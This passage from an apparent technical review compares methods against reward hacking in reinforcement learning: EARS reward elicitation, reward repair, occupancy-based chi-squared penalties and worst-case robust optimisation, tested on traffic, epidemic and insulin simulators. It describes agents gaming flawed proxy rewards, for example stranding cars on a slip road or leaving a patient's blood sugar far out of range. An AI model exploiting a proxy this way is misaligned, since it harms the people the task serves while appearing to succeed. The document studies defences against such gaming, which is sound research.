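| Traffic: mean speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

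Direct prompting worked well for mean speed, which takes one line of code. For the patient's health, the detailed description was hardly better than no description, which scored 0.16. The detailed description mentions a "non-linear transformation" of blood sugar without giving the formula, so the language model had to guess it. EARS partly avoids this problem, because choosing the healthier of two patients doesn't require the formula.

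Two other true rewards were harder for both methods. One is a traffic reward for speed, safe distances and smooth driving. With the detailed description, direct prompting scored 0.17 and EARS 0.20, and with the realistic description EARS did worse than direct prompting. The other extends the epidemic reward to include the political cost of tightening rules while infections are low. With the detailed description, this lowered EARS's score from 0.71 to 0.32, and with the realistic description neither method came close to the true ranking.

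EARS scored 0.73 on the epidemic task with political cost when a formula based on the true reward supplied 2,000 noisy preferences. This suggests that its features could express much of the objective and that the language model's answers were the weaker part. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted the formula to the same runs they used for scoring, which inflates the result.

No human stakeholders took part here either. People may find it hard to compare lists of totals, especially for epidemics that couldn't happen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave this question to a future study with experts.

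A high coefficient also doesn't show that a reward is safe to optimise. The 500 runs came from agents at various stages of training on the true reward, so they may include few of the strange behaviours that an agent trained on a flawed reward would find. Pan and colleagues had already found strong correlations for some proxies that agents later hacked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train agents on the rewards that EARS produced, because of the amount of computing required.

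Another limit is that EARS can accurately reproduce a flawed reward. It scored 0.95 at reproducing the mean-speed reward, which strands cars on the slip road. In the realistic description, one car may "slow down or wait a moment on the ramp" to prevent a jam. Most readers would agree to that without realising that an agent might leave the car there indefinitely.

### Staying close to the base policy

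Even if nobody can correct the reward, a designer can still discourage behaviour on which it hasn't been checked. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract from the proxy return a penalty that grows as the agent departs from a base policy. Their method resembles the detectors that compare an agent with a trusted policy, but it acts during training instead of raising an alarm afterwards.

The result depends on how the designer measures the departure. The KL penalty that developers often use compares the two policies' *action distributions*, meaning their choices in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues compare *occupancy measures*, which describe how much time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair, with later steps discounted.

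Small differences in action can add up to large differences in occupancy. Suppose a car on a slip road has a 10% chance of merging each second under the base policy and a 1% chance under the agent's. In any given second, the car will most likely wait under either policy. After a minute, it is still on the slip road in 0.2% of cases under the base policy and 55% under the agent's. In the insulin simulator, an agent that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy similarly left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

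Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*. Writing μ for the agent's occupancy of a state and action, and μ₀ for the base policy's, the two measures are

KL = sum of μ × ln(μ/μ₀)

χ² = sum of μ × (μ/μ₀ − 1).

Because of the logarithm, KL divergence only lightly penalises behaviour that is extremely rare under the base policy. The agent that gets a one-in-a-billion score once in 1,000 trips has a KL divergence of only 0.013 but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000.

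The agent then maximises

proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ_P × √(1 − r²).

Here r is the correlation from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy, and σ_P is the proxy's standard deviation. The penalty should be larger when the correlation is weaker.

The guarantee concerns average reward per step. Let p be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. Its gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

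(p − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.8, p = 1 and χ² = 1.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.33 standard deviations. If the agent departs further to get the same proxy gain, with χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties on action distributions fail to give such a guarantee in general.

In a large simulator, the divergence is estimated by training a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the base policy. The table shows how much each penalty closed the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. The percentages are based on median results over five runs.

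| What the penalty compares | Divergence | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action distributions | KL | 70% | 1% | −3% |
| Action distributions | χ² | 73% | 0% | −8% |
| Occupancy of states | KL | 70% | 21% | 49% |
| Occupancy of states | χ² | 7% | 16% | 61% |
| Occupancy of states and actions | KL | 76% | 6% | 81% |
| Occupancy of states and actions | χ² | 84% | 11% | 86% |

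These penalties prevented the disastrous median results that agents reached without a penalty. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the best of them achieved most of the available improvement. Penalties on action distributions barely helped in the epidemic and insulin tasks, which supports the argument for basing penalties on occupancy.

The case for chi-squared divergence is weaker. It usually helped, but KL divergence did better in the epidemic and traffic tasks when the penalty compared only states. In the traffic task, though, results with that KL penalty varied enormously between runs, which suggests that at least one agent still hacked the reward.

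Even the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap in the epidemic task. A good plan there may look quite different from the plans the base policy imitates. A strong penalty keeps the agent close to mediocre behaviour, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. Reward repair can avoid this trade-off because it changes the reward. It beat Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty in the repair experiments, but it learned from thousands of comparisons that were not available to the penalty method.

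The percentages are also optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward, a choice that a developer can't make without knowing the true reward.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

In their 2026 work on correlated proxies, Liu and colleagues treat the unknown true reward as an opponent. They look for the policy whose return is highest under the worst true reward that the correlation allows:

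maximise over policies [minimum over all rewards with correlation r of the policy's return].

The worst reward is low in states that the agent visits much more often than the base policy does, apart from what the proxy explains. If a traffic agent often leaves cars on the slip road and human drivers hardly ever do, the method treats this as about as bad as the correlation allows.

Liu and colleagues solve the inner problem exactly, so the algorithm doesn't have to search through rewards. In the same units as before, the agent maximises

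r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

This is the smallest possible gain in true reward. In the earlier example, with χ² = 1.5, the robust formula guarantees a gain of 0.38, compared with 0.33 from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. But both guarantees cross zero when χ² equals p²/(1 − r²), so the robust formula doesn't certify an improvement for any policy that the bound leaves in doubt. It does measure the worst case exactly, which can lead training to a better policy.

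Liu and colleagues report that their method beats Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on worst-case reward in every environment they tested, and has a higher and steadier average over a wide range of correlations. The worst-case result is partly to be expected, because the new method optimises worst-case reward. The average result is more informative, though it still depends on which true rewards the researchers consider.

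A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The worst case is then a short list of weights that people can read. A city might learn that its traffic policy would do most damage if residents cared strongly about waiting times on slip roads, and could then ask residents whether they do. But the method no longer prepares for harms that the known features leave out.

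### What the methods take for granted

Both penalty methods need a base policy that is already acceptable. Recorded human driving is an obvious candidate for autonomous driving, at least for steering and braking, but there is no comparable record of how a city's fleet of empty robotaxis should behave. In a new epidemic, the base policy might be whatever governments did last time, which could include closing schools for too long. A penalty would make it harder for the agent to correct that mistake.

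The correlation is even harder to establish. People could score a sample of ordinary driving, and an engineer could compare their scores with the proxy. But rare disasters can ruin that estimate. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy, except that it subtracts 10,000 points for a crash. The proxy has a standard deviation of 1, and crashes occur in one moment in a million, whatever the proxy's value. A sample of 100,000 moments has a 90% chance of containing no crash and would show a perfect correlation. The actual correlation is

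1/√(1 + 10,000² × 0.000001) ≈ 0.10.

The engineer would remove the penalty, even though the true correlation calls for one almost as strong as the formula allows. Assuming a low correlation is safer, but then improvement can be proved only if the agent stays very close to the base policy. The experiments don't test whether anyone can estimate the correlation without the true reward, because the researchers had it.

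The other shared premise is that success in these simulators carries over to real roads and governments. Reward repair can correct only the exploits that a simulator reproduces. EARS can write a reward without a simulator, but someone still has to train an agent on that reward somewhere. Results may not carry over between simulators either. An earlier way of learning corrections from preferences did well on robotics tasks but poorly on the tasks used to test reward repair. The reward repair paper suggests that the robotics proxies may already have led agents towards the goal. The experiments on all four methods also rely largely on the same few benchmarks, so a method could suit those tasks and few others.

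### A late harm that nobody has named

If nobody has thought about the harm school closures do to children's learning, EARS would leave it out unless the language models proposed it and could find an observation to measure it with, such as the number of days schools are closed. Its first stage discards any objective that the data can't measure, however important.

Reward repair can work even if nobody has named the harm. Someone comparing two epidemics might dislike the one with more closed schools, and the correction could pick this up. But the harm must be visible in the run, and a 192-day simulation wouldn't show lower test scores a year later. In the experiments, the simulated judges also used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so harm on the last day had only 15% of its full weight. In the insulin task, where a step is five minutes, harm after two days had about 0.3% of its full weight.

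*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards where value estimates or human raters disagree. But raters won't disagree about a harm that none of them has considered, so using their ratings more cautiously wouldn't correct for it.

An occupancy penalty offers some protection against harms that nobody has identified. For any quantity that depends only on the state and action, measured or not, the agent's average can differ from the base policy's by at most √χ² standard deviations. A χ² of 0.04, for example, limits the difference to 0.2 standard deviations. The robust method goes further and treats unfamiliar behaviour as bad unless the correlation is evidence otherwise.

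Lost learning depends on how long schools have been closed, though, and a planner's state may record only whether they are closed today. Occupancy is discounted, so departures from the base policy count for less late in an episode. And if the base policy already harms children, staying close to it preserves the harm. Designers could add the total days of closure to the state and use a discount factor closer to 1, but they would first have to suspect that long closures matter.
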